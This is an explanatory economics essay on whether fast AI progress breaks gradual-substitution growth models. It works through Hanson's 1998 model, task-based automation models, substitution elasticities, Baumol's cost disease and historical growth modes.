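# Would rapid capability growth invalidate economic models of gradual AI substitution?

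## What is a model of gradual substitution, and what would make it invalid?

A gradual substitution model is an economic model in which machines take over human jobs one after another as the machines get cheaper, while markets set wages, prices and investment. Economists have known since at least 1821, when David Ricardo wrote about machinery, that machines that replace workers could dramatically change wages and population, but for a long time few worked out the consequences. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, extended a standard theory of economic growth to include machines that do what people do. Critics on an internet mailing list immediately objected that the machines, and the weapons that came with them, would overturn the economy his equations described. The argument has continued since, and it is often hard to follow because "gradual"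 and "invalid" each have more than one meaning.

### One job, one falling price

Suppose a customer support worker earns 20 dollars an hour and closes four requests an hour, so each request costs the employer 5 dollars. A machine can do the same work for 40 dollars a request, and that cost halves every two years. It falls to 20 dollars after two years, 10 after four, and 5 after six. After that, the machine is cheaper than the worker.

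In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) add two costs that real employers face. They include the machine's failed attempts in its computing cost, and they count the human time spent checking its answers. If w is the human cost of a request, c is the computing cost, and v is the share of the old human time that checking still takes, the employer switches when c + vw ≤ w, or equivalently when c ≤ (1 − v)w. If a person spends three minutes checking what used to take fifteen, v is 0.2, and the computing cost has to fall to $4 rather than $5, which takes 6.6 years instead of six. Any one-off cost of fitting the machine into the firm's systems delays the switch further.

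The employer saves nothing on the day of the switch, because the two methods cost the same. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) show more generally that the switch itself adds nothing to productivity, and that the gain comes from moving the work to something that keeps getting cheaper. Two years later, computing costs 2 dollars and the whole request costs 3. But if checking still takes a person three minutes at the old wage, the request will always cost at least 1 dollar, however cheap computing gets. Checking is a weak link, meaning an essential task that improves slowly and therefore limits total output.

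A worker who wants to keep closing requests now has to match the machine's price. Korinek states the general rule in *The economics of transformative AI* that if a machine can do a job, competition drives the wage for that job to the machine's cost. Restrepo (2025) derives the long-run version, in which wages settle at the cost of the computing power that could reproduce a person's work.

If prices halve every two years, an employer who buys a machine for 100,000 dollars will own something worth about 71,000 a year later, and must earn back that loss plus interest to break even. Renting doesn't avoid the problem, since the rent has to cover the same loss. So a fast price fall brings the switching date closer but also gives buyers a reason to wait, and Hanson's model includes both effects. Employers can also automate only part of a task. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics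 of Human and AI Collaboration*, model employers who choose how accurate a system to pay for. The last few points of accuracy cost far more than the first, so it is often cheapest to leave the hardest part of the work to people. For work that computer vision could do, they estimate that individual firms would find it worthwhile to automate tasks that account for about 11% of the pay for that work. The share rises sharply if one supplier can spread the development cost across the whole economy.

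The assumed rate of halving every two years may be too slow. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that the posted price per token, at constant quality, fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, or by half in about 16 months. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), with different data and a longer period, puts the fall at 71% a year, or by half in under seven months. But an employer cares about the price per closed request, and Zhu's data do not establish that the quality-adjusted price per completed task fell.

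Some support jobs seem to have reached the switching point. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts call centre headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, a decline that coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. Most employers have not cut staff because of AI. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 21% of the 275 service leaders surveyed by the research firm Gartner said their organisations had reduced the number of human agents because of AI.

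### The economist's vocabulary

To model a whole economy rather than one job, economists use a production function, a formula that calculates output from the quantities of inputs. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a survey of the models, writes it as Y = F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings) and L is labour. A simple example is Y = √(K × L). With 100 machines and 100 workers, output is 100.

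The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it. If 100 workers and 100 machines produce 100 units of output, and a 101st worker raises that to about 100.5, the marginal product of labour is 0.5. In a competitive market this is also the wage, because a firm that pays less loses its workers to rivals and a firm that pays more lets workers go. Each machine likewise earns 0.5, so the 100 workers and 100 machines together earn 100, the whole output.

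If the number of machines rises to 400, output rises to 200 and the marginal product of a worker rises from 0.5 to 1. The wage doubles, although the workers are no more skilled than before. These machines are a complement to labour, an input that raises the value of another input. If we then add 300 machines of a different kind, which do the workers' own job, the economy has the equivalent of 400 workers. Output doubles again to 400, four times its original level, but the marginal product of a worker falls back to 0.5 and the wage returns to where it started. These new machines are a substitute, an input that replaces another.

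A computer substitutes for the person whose job it takes over and complements the people in all the other jobs. Hanson uses this to reconcile two centuries of rising wages with a forecast that wages will eventually fall.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input or task can replace another. If machine time gets 1% cheaper relative to labour and employers respond by using 2% more of it relative to labour, the elasticity is 2. If they use only 0.5% more, it is 0.5. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. At infinity, employers use only whichever is cheaper.

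Much of the dispute depends on this number. Suppose an economy has two equally important tasks, and machines become 100 times as productive at one while productivity at the other stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution between the tasks | Total output is multiplied by | Limit if the first task improves forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 30 | none |
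| infinite | 50.5 | none |

When the elasticity of substitution between two tasks is below 1, the scarce task limits total output, and even infinite progress on the other task leaves output finite. Jones and Tonetti assume that this elasticity is below 1. Trammell and Korinek report that estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are also below 1 in a variety of settings, but add that it may not be constant.

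A continuous growth rate is the rate at which something grows at each instant, with the growth itself compounding. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by that rate. At 4.3% a year, close to the world economy's growth rate when Hanson wrote, output doubles every 16 years; at 45% it doubles every 18 months. A price that halves every two years has a continuous growth rate of about minus 35%. Korinek gives the equivalent growth in what the same money buys as 41% a year, which is the gain from one year's end to the next; over two years, 1.41 times 1.41 is about 2. In this literature, explosive growth usually means world output growing by 30% a year or more, about ten times the modern rate.

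### Two meanings of "gradual"

In a gradual substitution model, machines take over jobs one by one, but the economy doesn't necessarily change slowly.

Suppose machines now cost 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 times as much as people in five jobs, and each job switches to machines once they cost no more than people. If machine costs halve every two years, the jobs switch in years two, four, six, eight and ten. If costs halve every two months, the jobs switch in the same order and by the same rule, but the last switches after ten months. In Hanson's example, machines go from doing a quarter of all job types to three quarters in four years.

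In Jones and Tonetti's model, tasks pass from people to machines one at a time, but the speed of economic growth depends heavily on the parameters. When they set the parameters to match the history of American private business, growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075. When they assume the whole economy automates the way the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060.

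AI capabilities can also advance quickly while the economic gains come late. In Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the gains from AI are large but late, because most of the weak links have to be removed before growth speeds up. Conversable Economist's summary of his case, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), stresses that Jones readily accepts very rapid progress in AI capabilities. So a record AI result does not by itself refute a gradual model, nor does a year without unusual output growth confirm one.

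These models have a reputation for slowness partly because economists usually study only the versions in which growth per person stays steady, as it roughly has in rich countries for two centuries. The equations do not require steady growth, but Trammell and Korinek call this focus on it a widespread norm among economists.

### Three ways to fail

The mildest way the model can fail is by using the wrong numbers. If the cost of closing a support request halves every six months rather than every two years, the employer in the example switches after 20 months, not 6.6 years. The forecast would be badly off, but the rule behind it would still hold. Much of the current dispute is about the model's inputs in this way. Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reaches 13% growth by 2040, while in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, mainly because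 he thinks automation will come sooner.

Wrong equations are a more serious problem, since no choice of numbers will fix them. The usual criticism is that the equations leave out feedback from output to growth. If output grows at a constant 5% a year, it doubles every 14 years. If instead the growth rate rises in proportion to output, from 5% now to 10% once output has doubled, the first doubling takes ten years, the second five and the third two and a half, and output becomes infinite after 20 years. There is then no steady state, a path on which growth stays constant. When Hanson let technology improve with production experience in his own model, a small fall in the share of output going to human labour was enough to eliminate steady growth.

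Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, finds a gap of this sort in Jones and Tonetti's model. The model has a single stock of ideas, in which an idea about AI counts the same as any other. It therefore cannot represent recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes better AI. Coey also doubts that the parameters governing how research produces ideas, which Jones and Tonetti draw from 40 or more years of data, will stay constant once AI changes how scientists work. If they do change, the first two failures become hard to distinguish, because a constant that changes with AI should have been a variable.

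Equations can also omit physical limits. Infinite income in 2060 is a purely mathematical result, because the laws of physics or the available matter and energy must limit income before then.

The third failure is that a model's background assumptions stop being true, even though its mathematics is still valid. Every model of this family assumes that owners keep what they own, that people trade because they want to, that many separate actors compete, and that prices have time to adjust. *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* argues that sufficiently advanced AI could break such assumptions, which are often so basic that economists never write them down. On this account, property is often a database entry that a state is willing and able to enforce. Competition presupposes that someone can count the competitors, which is difficult if AI systems can copy, split and merge themselves.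 The distinction between capital and labour may also stop making sense for machines that multiply like capital and act like workers.

In Hanson's model, human wages can collapse while human incomes soar, provided people keep owning a constant share of the capital. If they lose that share, his reassurance about human incomes could fail even if his figures for output are exactly right. Hanson's other work supports the assumption about trade, however. He argues in *Dreams of Autarky* that futurists habitually underrate how much everyone depends on exchange with others.

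Time to adjust is easier to quantify. If a support worker negotiates pay once a year and machine costs halve every two years, the machine gets 29% cheaper between negotiations. If costs halve every two months, it gets 98% cheaper, and the agreed wage no longer reflects what the machine costs.

### What each side claims

Defenders of gradual models say that markets and bottlenecks will remain however good machines get. Jones gives the example of computers, which invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert. Hanson offers a different defence. He expects growth to become very fast and thinks ordinary economics can describe it. His complaint about the critics in *Re: Professional intuitions* (Hanson, 1998) was that anyone arguing for a rate of change has to include time in the argument.

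Critics say that capabilities will grow beyond anything the models can represent. The mailing-list thread *Singularity* contains the boldest version of this hypothesis, in which AI a few times more intelligent than people would move very quickly to nanotechnology and to billions of times human intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, held that no simple quantitative model was any good, including his own, and that the people to ask about nanotechnology were its engineers (Yudkowsky (1998), *Professional intuitions*). A week later, in *Re: Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (1998) predicted that growth on Hanson's scale would shatter national economies and probably end in war, and pointed to an argument that self-replicating factories would tempt rival states to strike first. Hanson (1998) replied the same day by asking how this was an objection,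 since he had forecast growth, wages and population, and a forecast of war did not contradict any of them.

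## How does a gradual substitution model work, and how fast can it run?

In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, Hanson (1998) used a few pages of algebra to forecast growth, wages and population. He started with the standard growth model, in which output depends on labour, capital and a level of technology that rises at a steady rate, and changed as little of it as he could. He added a separate term for computers, because their price falls much faster than other prices, and let them do people's jobs.

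### From the production equation to the wage

Hanson writes output as

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, from factories to education. An exponent is roughly the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. Hanson calls the exponents product shares, because with constant returns each would equal the share of output that goes to its input. He sets them at .25 for labour, .5 for other capital and .02 for computers, so doubling the number of computers raises output by only 1.4%, while doubling the number of workers raises it by 19%. The shares add up to .77. Doubling every input therefore raises output by 71% rather than 100%, as if something else that production needs, such as land, stayed fixed.

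In Hanson's model, machine intelligence enters production only as labour. He sets L = H + U, where H is people and U is machines doing people's work, and one unit of U replaces one person. These machines cost the same as ordinary computers, whose price P halves every two years. The model doesn't specify when the machines are invented. As Trammell and Korinek point out, robots that can fully replace people might already be feasible, but nobody would build one until it cost less than the wage.

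To find that moment, Hanson uses arbitrage: investors move money from whatever pays less to whatever pays more until the returns match. A building's yearly earnings have to match the interest rate. A computer has to earn more than that, because it loses value while it works:

yearly earnings = (interest rate + rate of price decline) × price

Suppose the interest rate is 6% and a machine worker costs a million dollars. If its price halves every two years, a continuous decline of 34.7% a year, the machine has to earn about 407,000 dollars a year to cover interest and the fall in its price. A person does the same job for 50,000 dollars, so nobody builds the machine. Wages rise with output per person, which grows at 2.8% a year in Hanson's example. After 5.6 years, the machine has to earn only 58,500 dollars a year, which is what the person now earns, and investors start building.

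From then on the wage cannot stay above the machine's required earnings, because investors would build more machines and the extra labour would bring the wage back down. So the wage follows the price of computers and halves every two years. In the example it is $14,600 four years after the switch and about $1,800 after ten. Hanson notes that wages might well fall below what a person needs to live on, if machines can be kept running for less.

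### The growth formula

Let a be the growth rate of general technology, h that of the human population, and p the rate at which computer prices decline. On a steady path,

growth of output = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

The numerator adds up all the outside sources of growth. The denominator accounts for reinvestment. Part of any extra output goes into buildings and computers, which then produce more output, so growth is faster when a larger share of production comes from inputs that output can buy.

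Once machines do human work, labour becomes one of those things. Its share moves to computers, so α becomes 0 and γ becomes .27. With technology growing at 1% a year and population at 1.5%:

Before: (.01 + .25 × .015 + .02 × .347) / (1 − .5 − .02) = .0207 / .48 = 4.3% a year

After: (.01 + .27 × .347) / (1 − .5 − .27) = .1036 / .23 = 45% a year

The doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. A factor of five comes from the numerator, because falling computer prices now affect 27% of production instead of 2%. The remaining factor of two comes from the denominator, because the economy can build workers instead of waiting for people to have children.

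Small changes in the denominator greatly change the doubling time. Hanson raises all three shares by 20% and lowers technology growth so that the economy before substitution still grows at about the same rate. The denominator after substitution then falls from .23 to .076, and the doubling time drops below six months.

Nothing in the formula sets a top speed. Growth after substitution rises almost in proportion to the rate at which computer prices fall:

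| Computer prices halve every | Output doubles every (before substitution) | Output doubles every (after substitution) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 16 years | 18 months |
| 16 months | 14 years | 13 months |
| 6 months | 8 years | 5 months |
| 2 months | 3.4 years | 51 days |

Zhu found that the price of AI per token halves every sixteen months, though the price per finished task may be falling more slowly. If a critic argues only that AI will improve much faster than Hanson assumed, that changes one number in the formula's numerator, and the formula still yields a result.

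Hanson expected readers to find 45% hard to believe. He pointed to his own projection from the history of world output. Its median forecast was that output would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, which has not happened.

On the 45% path, the number of machine workers doubles about every ten months. Output per worker, counting machines as workers, halves every two years, and so does the wage. If people as a group keep a constant share of the capital, income per person doubles about every 19 months, slightly slower than total output because the population is growing.

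The wage forecast is much more fragile than the growth forecast, because it depends on how much the owners of capital want to be served by humans. Some customers may pay for service from a real person, perhaps for the status of it. If such jobs keep a share of .05, the doubling time after substitution is 27 months instead of 18, which is still very fast. But wages then take a constant share of a rapidly growing output, so they rise by about 30% a year instead of halving every two years.

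### The border job

In this simplest version, computers become cost-effective in every human job at the same moment, which is not how automation has gone so far. Hanson's second version orders jobs from 0 to 1 by how much better people are at them than computers. At any time, computers do every job below a border job and people do those above it, and the border moves up as computers get cheaper.

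At the border between the tasks people do and the tasks machines do, a person and a machine cost the same for the same work. The wage therefore equals the yearly cost of a machine multiplied by the number of machines needed to match one person at the border. If a machine costs $10,000 a year and a person does the work of four machines, the wage is $40,000. Since machine costs halve every two years, the wage can rise only while that number more than doubles every two years.

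While computers do few jobs, wages rise as long as output grows faster than population, which fits the record so far. Later, wages can keep rising if the human advantage in the hardest jobs keeps climbing steeply enough, but if that advantage levels off, they eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a reason to take continued wage growth seriously, because perception, movement and handling objects often need enormous amounts of computing, while mathematics and logic need relatively little. If physical tasks need enough computing, people can keep doing them for a long time and keep a positive share of income.

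Hanson uses the border to show how quickly the change could come. He supposes that the human advantage is three times as great in the job three quarters of the way along the line as in the job one quarter of the way along. Machines could then go from doing 25% of job types to doing 75% in four years.

For the border to move that far, output per person has to rise ninefold relative to the cost of a machine. One factor of three comes from the greater human advantage at the border, and another from people's share of the jobs, and so of the pay, shrinking to a third. Machine costs fall by a factor of four in four years, so output per person has to grow by the remaining factor of 2.25, or 22% a year. Hanson assumes this growth rate in the example rather than deriving it. At the ordinary growth rate of 2.8%, the same change takes just under six years. In the four-year case, wages end up a quarter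 lower because the human advantage at the border triples while machine costs fall by a factor of four.

Hanson offers no evidence for the factor of three, and the speed depends heavily on it. If people's relative advantage differed by a factor of a thousand between the same two jobs, the change would take about 21 years at ordinary growth.

His results also hold in a third version of the model, which separates hardware from software and raw labour from education. In this version, only the price of hardware falls quickly.

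### Where steady growth disappears

So far, technological progress has been exogenous, meaning that Hanson assumes its rate. In one short variation he makes it endogenous, so that the economy itself produces the progress through learning by doing. General technology improves with total output to date, and computers get cheaper with all the computing done to date.

He sets the strength of both effects so that the economy before substitution looks as it did: output doubles every 16 years and computer prices halve every two. That requires technology to improve by 17% with each doubling of cumulative output, and computer prices to fall by 46% with each doubling of cumulative computing. The growth formula becomes

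growth of output = αh / (1 − β − φ − γ/(1 − ψ))

where φ, about .23, is the strength of learning in general technology and ψ, about .89, is its strength in computers. Since 1/(1 − ψ) is about 9, moving .01 of production from people to machines takes .09 off the denominator, and the denominator is only .087 to begin with.

| Human share (α) | Denominator | Output doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| .25 | .087 | 16 years |
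| .241 | .006 | 13 months |
| .24 | −.003 | no steady path |

With exogenous technology, lowering the human share to .241 only cut the doubling time from 16 years to 14. With learning by doing, steady growth becomes impossible once machines take over just 4% of human work. Past that point, each round of growth improves technology enough to make the next round faster, so the growth rate keeps rising. The model's author thus found a case in which better numbers would not make the formula work, because it assumes steady growth.

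How early this happens depends on the assumption that experience drives all technical progress. In a milder case, which Hanson did not work out, experience would account for half of the progress in general technology and in computer prices, and the other half would happen regardless. A steady path would then last until the human share had fallen to about .057, by which time machines would have taken over more than three quarters of human work. The breaking point would come much later, but still before full substitution.

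Hanson nevertheless built the rest of the paper on exogenous growth. When Doug Bailey, a reader on the mailing list, suggested that endogenous theory might suit AI better, Hanson answered that endogenous theory allows more variation in growth rates and that economists agree less about how to model it. He wanted to avoid the accusation that he had "cooked" the speedup. That is a good reason if the aim is to convince sceptical economists, but it also means that he never meant the 45% as a best guess. The choice is conservative only about feedback, since the model also assumes perfect substitution and unlimited numbers of new machines, which both push the estimate up.

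### What the equations take for granted

Hanson states most of his simplifications openly, and critics have attacked several of them. One is that builders deliver capital instantly. This assumption matters little when prices fall at a moderate pace. If prices halve every two years, a machine that arrives a year after payment has lost 29% of its value. If they halve every two months, it has lost more than 98%, and construction time matters more than almost anything in the model. Hanson also assumes that capital never wears out.

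The interest rate must be constant on each steady path but need not be the same on both. For the kind of investor Hanson assumes, with an illustrative discount rate of 2% a year, the interest rate is roughly 2% plus the growth rate, or about 6% before substitution and 47% after. At 47%, a machine has to earn twice as much per dollar of its price as it does at 6%, which is equivalent to undoing two years of decline in computer prices. The economy would probably take some years to reach the fast path, and the steady-state formula does not describe that transition.

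Arbitrage requires that whoever pays for a machine recovers the money from its wages. When Joe Jenkins, another reader on the list, asked why Hanson had assumed slavery for sentient machines, Hanson replied that he had not, and that his results held with or without it. In the paper, machines can belong to investors, or they can own themselves and pay off the debt from their creation. In both cases, someone has to enforce the ownership or the debt. A constant 20% yearly risk of losing the machine would raise its required earnings by half and delay the switch by about a year, without changing the growth rate afterwards. If there were war or seizure on the scale that Yudkowsky predicted, investors could not do this calculation because they could not estimate their rate of loss.

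Jenkins also doubted that the machine population could grow as fast as employers wanted, because minds might not tolerate thousands of copies of themselves. Hanson accepted that politics might intervene, but thought the first step was to see what would happen if it did not.

The fall in computer prices has to continue for ever too; without it, growth after substitution would be about 4.3%, no faster than before.

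The remaining dispute is about quality. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) objects that Hanson does not model an agent smarter than any existing human, or ask whether it could invent agents smarter still. A correspondent had raised a milder objection in 1998, expecting machine managers and financiers to use capital far more efficiently. Hanson answered that cheaper computation already covered such gains. His equation counts a machine worth a thousand people as a thousand units of U. That seems reasonable for answering support requests, but much less obviously so for research, where a thousand ordinary physicists may not be able to do what one Einstein could.

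### Later task models

The economist Joseph Zeira published a similar idea in 1998, the same year as Hanson. Aghion, Jones and Jones present it in its simplest form in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Production consists of many tasks; capital does the automated ones and labour does the rest. If α now stands for the share of automated tasks, output per person grows at the rate of technology growth divided by 1 − α. As in Hanson's formula, automation raises growth by shrinking the denominator. With technology growing at 1% a year, automating a third of tasks gives growth of 1.5%, two thirds gives 3%, and nine tenths gives 10%.

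Zeira's model fits history poorly. It implies that growth and capital's share of income should have kept rising as automation continued after the Industrial Revolution, yet both were fairly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century. Aghion and colleagues address this by lowering the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is exactly 1 in Zeira's model and Hanson's. When the elasticity is below 1, an automated task becomes so cheap that spending on it falls as a share of income, and the share spent on tasks that people still do rises.

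If capital takes over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, growth can stay steady. In their example, capital's share of income levels off at about a third, even as the number of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year raises output as much as making every worker 2% more productive, which is about the annual gain in rich countries since the Industrial Revolution. Estimating how much the unautomated tasks hold back growth in practice requires models fitted to data.

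Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that growth can also stay stable under automation if people invent new tasks as quickly as machines take over old ones. Hanson acknowledged that he had left out new kinds of jobs. Trammell and Korinek doubt that new tasks can protect workers permanently, because people have a finite set of abilities, and machines that match all of them could do any new job as well as people can.

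The 2026 version of Trammell and Korinek's survey, published in the *Annual Review of Economics*, still draws on Hanson but relaxes his assumption that prices fall forever. In their model, even if the cost of a robot stays constant, wages rise as the economy grows and eventually exceed it. Falling prices only make this happen sooner.

They also keep Hanson's fixed input but give it a smaller share of income. His model left 23% for it, while natural resources earn less than 5%. With a fixed share of 5%, full automation of production raises steady growth more than tenfold, even before machines speed up research. So the large acceleration in Hanson's paper holds up well in later work.

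His result that wages fall is less robust, because it depends on both a fixed input and technology that improves robots as fast as it improves other equipment. In the 2023 version of the survey, Trammell and Korinek change only the second condition, so that technology improves equipment but not robots, and wages stagnate instead of falling. If robots are good but imperfect substitutes and no input is fixed, wages rise rapidly.

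The newest task model, in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), drops the assumption that capital is built instantly. It keeps the border rule and uses an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, but new capital arrives only if investors earn more on it, and displaced workers have to search for new jobs. In the middle scenario for 2030, fully adjusted capital would make wages 5.5% higher than they would be without AI. Because capital is still scarce, wages are only 1.9% higher, and the owners of capital collect the difference.

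In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, output is growing by 15% a year by 2030, half the usual threshold for explosive growth, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The model assumes that robotics does not advance. Korinek and colleagues add that the model cannot produce a singularity, because it omits some of the feedback between research and automation. This newest model therefore still largely lacks the kind of feedback that ended steady growth in Hanson's 1998 work.

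## Do faster-growing systems always come to dominate?

Some critics of gradual models argue from growth rates alone. They say the fastest-growing part of an economy eventually makes up nearly all of it, so once one part grows at machine speed, a model of the ordinary economy will soon describe almost none of the total.

Suppose a quantity starts as a share q of the total and grows at a continuous rate g₁, while everything else grows at a slower rate g₂. After t years,

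share = 1 / (1 + ((1 − q) / q) × e^(−(g₁ − g₂)t))

As t increases, the exponential term shrinks towards zero and the share tends to 1. Suppose a sector starts at 1% of the economy and grows at 45% a year, Hanson's rate after substitution, while the rest grows at 4.3%. The sector reaches half of the economy after about 11 years and 99% after about 23. A sector that starts at one millionth of the economy still reaches half, but after 34 years. The takeover is also hard to notice early, because total growth is an average of the two rates, weighted by their shares. In the first example, total growth is 4.7% at the start, 7% after five years, and nearly 25% when the sector reaches half.

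The formula holds only if the faster rate stays faster, the two quantities can be added together, and neither depends on the other. The first condition usually fails. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, notes that parts of the economy often grow much faster than the whole, but almost always slow down as the size of the whole begins to limit them. Companies slow down well before that. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* cites data from the investor ICONIQ on fast-growing software companies with revenues above $50 million, whose growth rates tend to fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. Even if the rate falls by only a third, a company that starts at $50 million and 100% growth will be growing more slowly than 4.3% by the time its revenue reaches $13 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic are exceptions so far, with revenue growth of 200–300% and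 about 800% in 2025, but both were far too small for the size of the world economy to limit them.

Constant percentage growth is an assumption. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that productivity across many countries and periods rises by constant amounts rather than constant percentages. If one quantity grows by 10 units a year and another by 5, the faster one's share of the total approaches two thirds, rather than the 100% it would approach if each grew by a constant percentage and it had the higher rate.

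Adding different outputs together also requires a common unit. Calculations and haircuts have no common unit except their price, and the price of whatever grows fastest tends to fall. If the world's computing doubles every two years while the price per calculation halves, spending on computing stays the same.

Finally, a fast sector can speed up a slow one. Suppose the 45% sector also supplies the slow sector each year with new capital worth 10% of the fast sector's size. The slow sector's growth then rises to 45%, and the fast sector's share levels off at 80%. If instead the fast sector needs, in fixed proportions, an input that only the slow sector makes, it cannot outgrow the slow sector for long.

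### What a fast-growing input is worth

In a market economy, an input's share of income depends on its price as well as its quantity. Let s be the elasticity of substitution between one input and the rest. When the relative quantity of the input rises by 1%, its relative price falls by 1/s per cent, so relative spending on it changes by 1 − 1/s per cent. Over larger changes, relative spending moves with

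(relative quantity)^((s − 1)/s)

The exponent is positive if s is above 1 and negative if s is below 1. So when inputs are hard to substitute, faster growth makes an input's share of income smaller. Suppose an input that earns 10% of income grows a thousandfold while everything else stays the same:

| Elasticity of substitution | Its relative price is divided by | Its share of income becomes | Total output is multiplied by |
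|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 2 |
| 2 | 32 | 78% | 16.5 |
| infinite | 1 | 99% | 101 |

In Trammell and Korinek's historical examples, a good's share of spending sometimes fell as the good became plentiful and sometimes rose. Food and other goods are poor substitutes, so as food became plentiful, people spent a smaller share of their income on it. Factory goods and handmade goods are close substitutes, so as factory goods became plentiful, people spent a larger share of their income on them.

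In Hanson's growth model, machine workers are perfect substitutes for people, so the share formula applies to them in full. On the fast path, they go from 1% of the workforce to half in under six years. This gradual model therefore predicts that the fastest-growing input will come to dominate, so pointing out that dominance does not refute the model.

A fast-improving sector can also shrink as a share of the economy, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease, which the economist William Baumol analysed in the 1960s. Suppose 50 people make furniture and 50 play music, all at the same wage, and customers always want the two in the same proportion. Furniture makers then become ten times as productive, while musicians' productivity stays the same. To keep the proportion, 9 people now make furniture and 91 play music. Since everyone earns the same wage, furniture's share of spending falls from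 half to 9%. Output of both rises by 82%, and it can never more than double, however productive furniture makers become.

Trammell and Korinek state the general rule that when inputs are strong complements, total growth converges to the growth rate of the slowest-growing input, and that input's share of income tends to 1.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) applies the rule to AI. As long as AI is only a tool that people must operate, its share of income tends to zero, even though it grows faster than human work. Once AI can do every essential task, the human share collapses, and income goes increasingly to the owners of computing hardware and robots, because these grow more slowly than the software that needs them. In both cases, software grows fastest but earns very little of the income.

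These results assume that people trade voluntarily and keep what they own. The musicians collect 91% of income because they can refuse to play for less. If the furniture makers could force them to play, or take what they own, scarcity would no longer protect the musicians, and the quantity of machines or weapons on each side would matter more than prices. Anyone who expects the fastest-growing party to dominate even when it depends on others therefore has to argue that these assumptions fail.

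### Hanson's growth modes

Faster-growing systems have taken over in the past, as when farming displaced hunting and industry then outgrew farming. Hanson fits curves to 54 estimates of world output that go back two million years. The simplest model adds several exponentials, one for each mode of growth, so each new mode takes over as in the share formula. Output from hunting doubles about every 230,000 years, from farming every 860 and from industry every 15. The fit also needs a mode with a 58-year doubling time, which Hanson finds hard to interpret.

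He prefers a version with only three modes, which allows for the elasticity between them. In this version, the takeover depends on the ratio of the new mode to the old one, raised to a power. For farming over hunting the power is 2.4, which makes the takeover sharper than under simple addition, as one would expect of two ways of life that compete for the same land. For industry over farming it is 0.094. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factories improved farming, so the two modes helped each other and the takeover was slow. With that power, industry needs about 430 years to go from 10% to 90% of the combined weight, compared with 40 years under simple addition. The faster-growing mode still comes to dominate eventually, because the power is positive.

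This version puts the halfway point of the industrial transition in 2020, which oddly implies that much of today's non-farm economy still belongs to the "farming" mode. Hanson concedes that this is evidence against reading the modes literally.

In the three-mode fit, each mode doubles roughly 150 to 240 times as fast as the one before. If the next mode follows the pattern, world output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. This narrow range rests on only three ratios, one of which compares human output with the growth of animal brains. Even if all the ratios come from the same distribution, the next one has a 50% chance of falling outside the range of the first three. The choice of curve matters at least as much, because the four-mode fit to the same data gives doubling times from under three weeks to four years.

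Timing is even less certain. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (June 1998) expected that a faster mode might begin within 50 years or so. His growth paper of the same year cited a median date of about 2025. The 2000 revision gives only sample dates, each assuming that the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings as some earlier mode did. These dates run from 1963 to 2162, and three had already passed when he published them.

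Hanson also tested the method by fitting the curves only to data up to 1900. The four-mode version predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the following century, and the three-mode version, which he prefers, predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold.

Most of the 54 data points also provide little evidence about transitions, because they fall within a growth mode rather than between two. For dates before 10,000 BC, Hanson has just two population estimates, and he infers output from population. Even the number of transitions depends on the model. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, assumes constant yearly gains in productivity and finds that the gains became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that there is no very strong reason to expect growth modes to follow any particular pattern, although Hanson's extrapolation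 may still be a reasonable best guess if they do. In the abstract of his paper's later version, Hanson writes only that the record "weakly suggests" a much faster mode within a century.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, raises a more basic objection to treating world output as a sum of separate exponentials. It would mean that the processes behind farming and industry were already growing among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, too small to notice. Roodman instead proposes a single process whose growth rate rises with its size. He estimates that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%, apart from random shocks. When the model is projected forward, output becomes infinite, with a median date of 2047.

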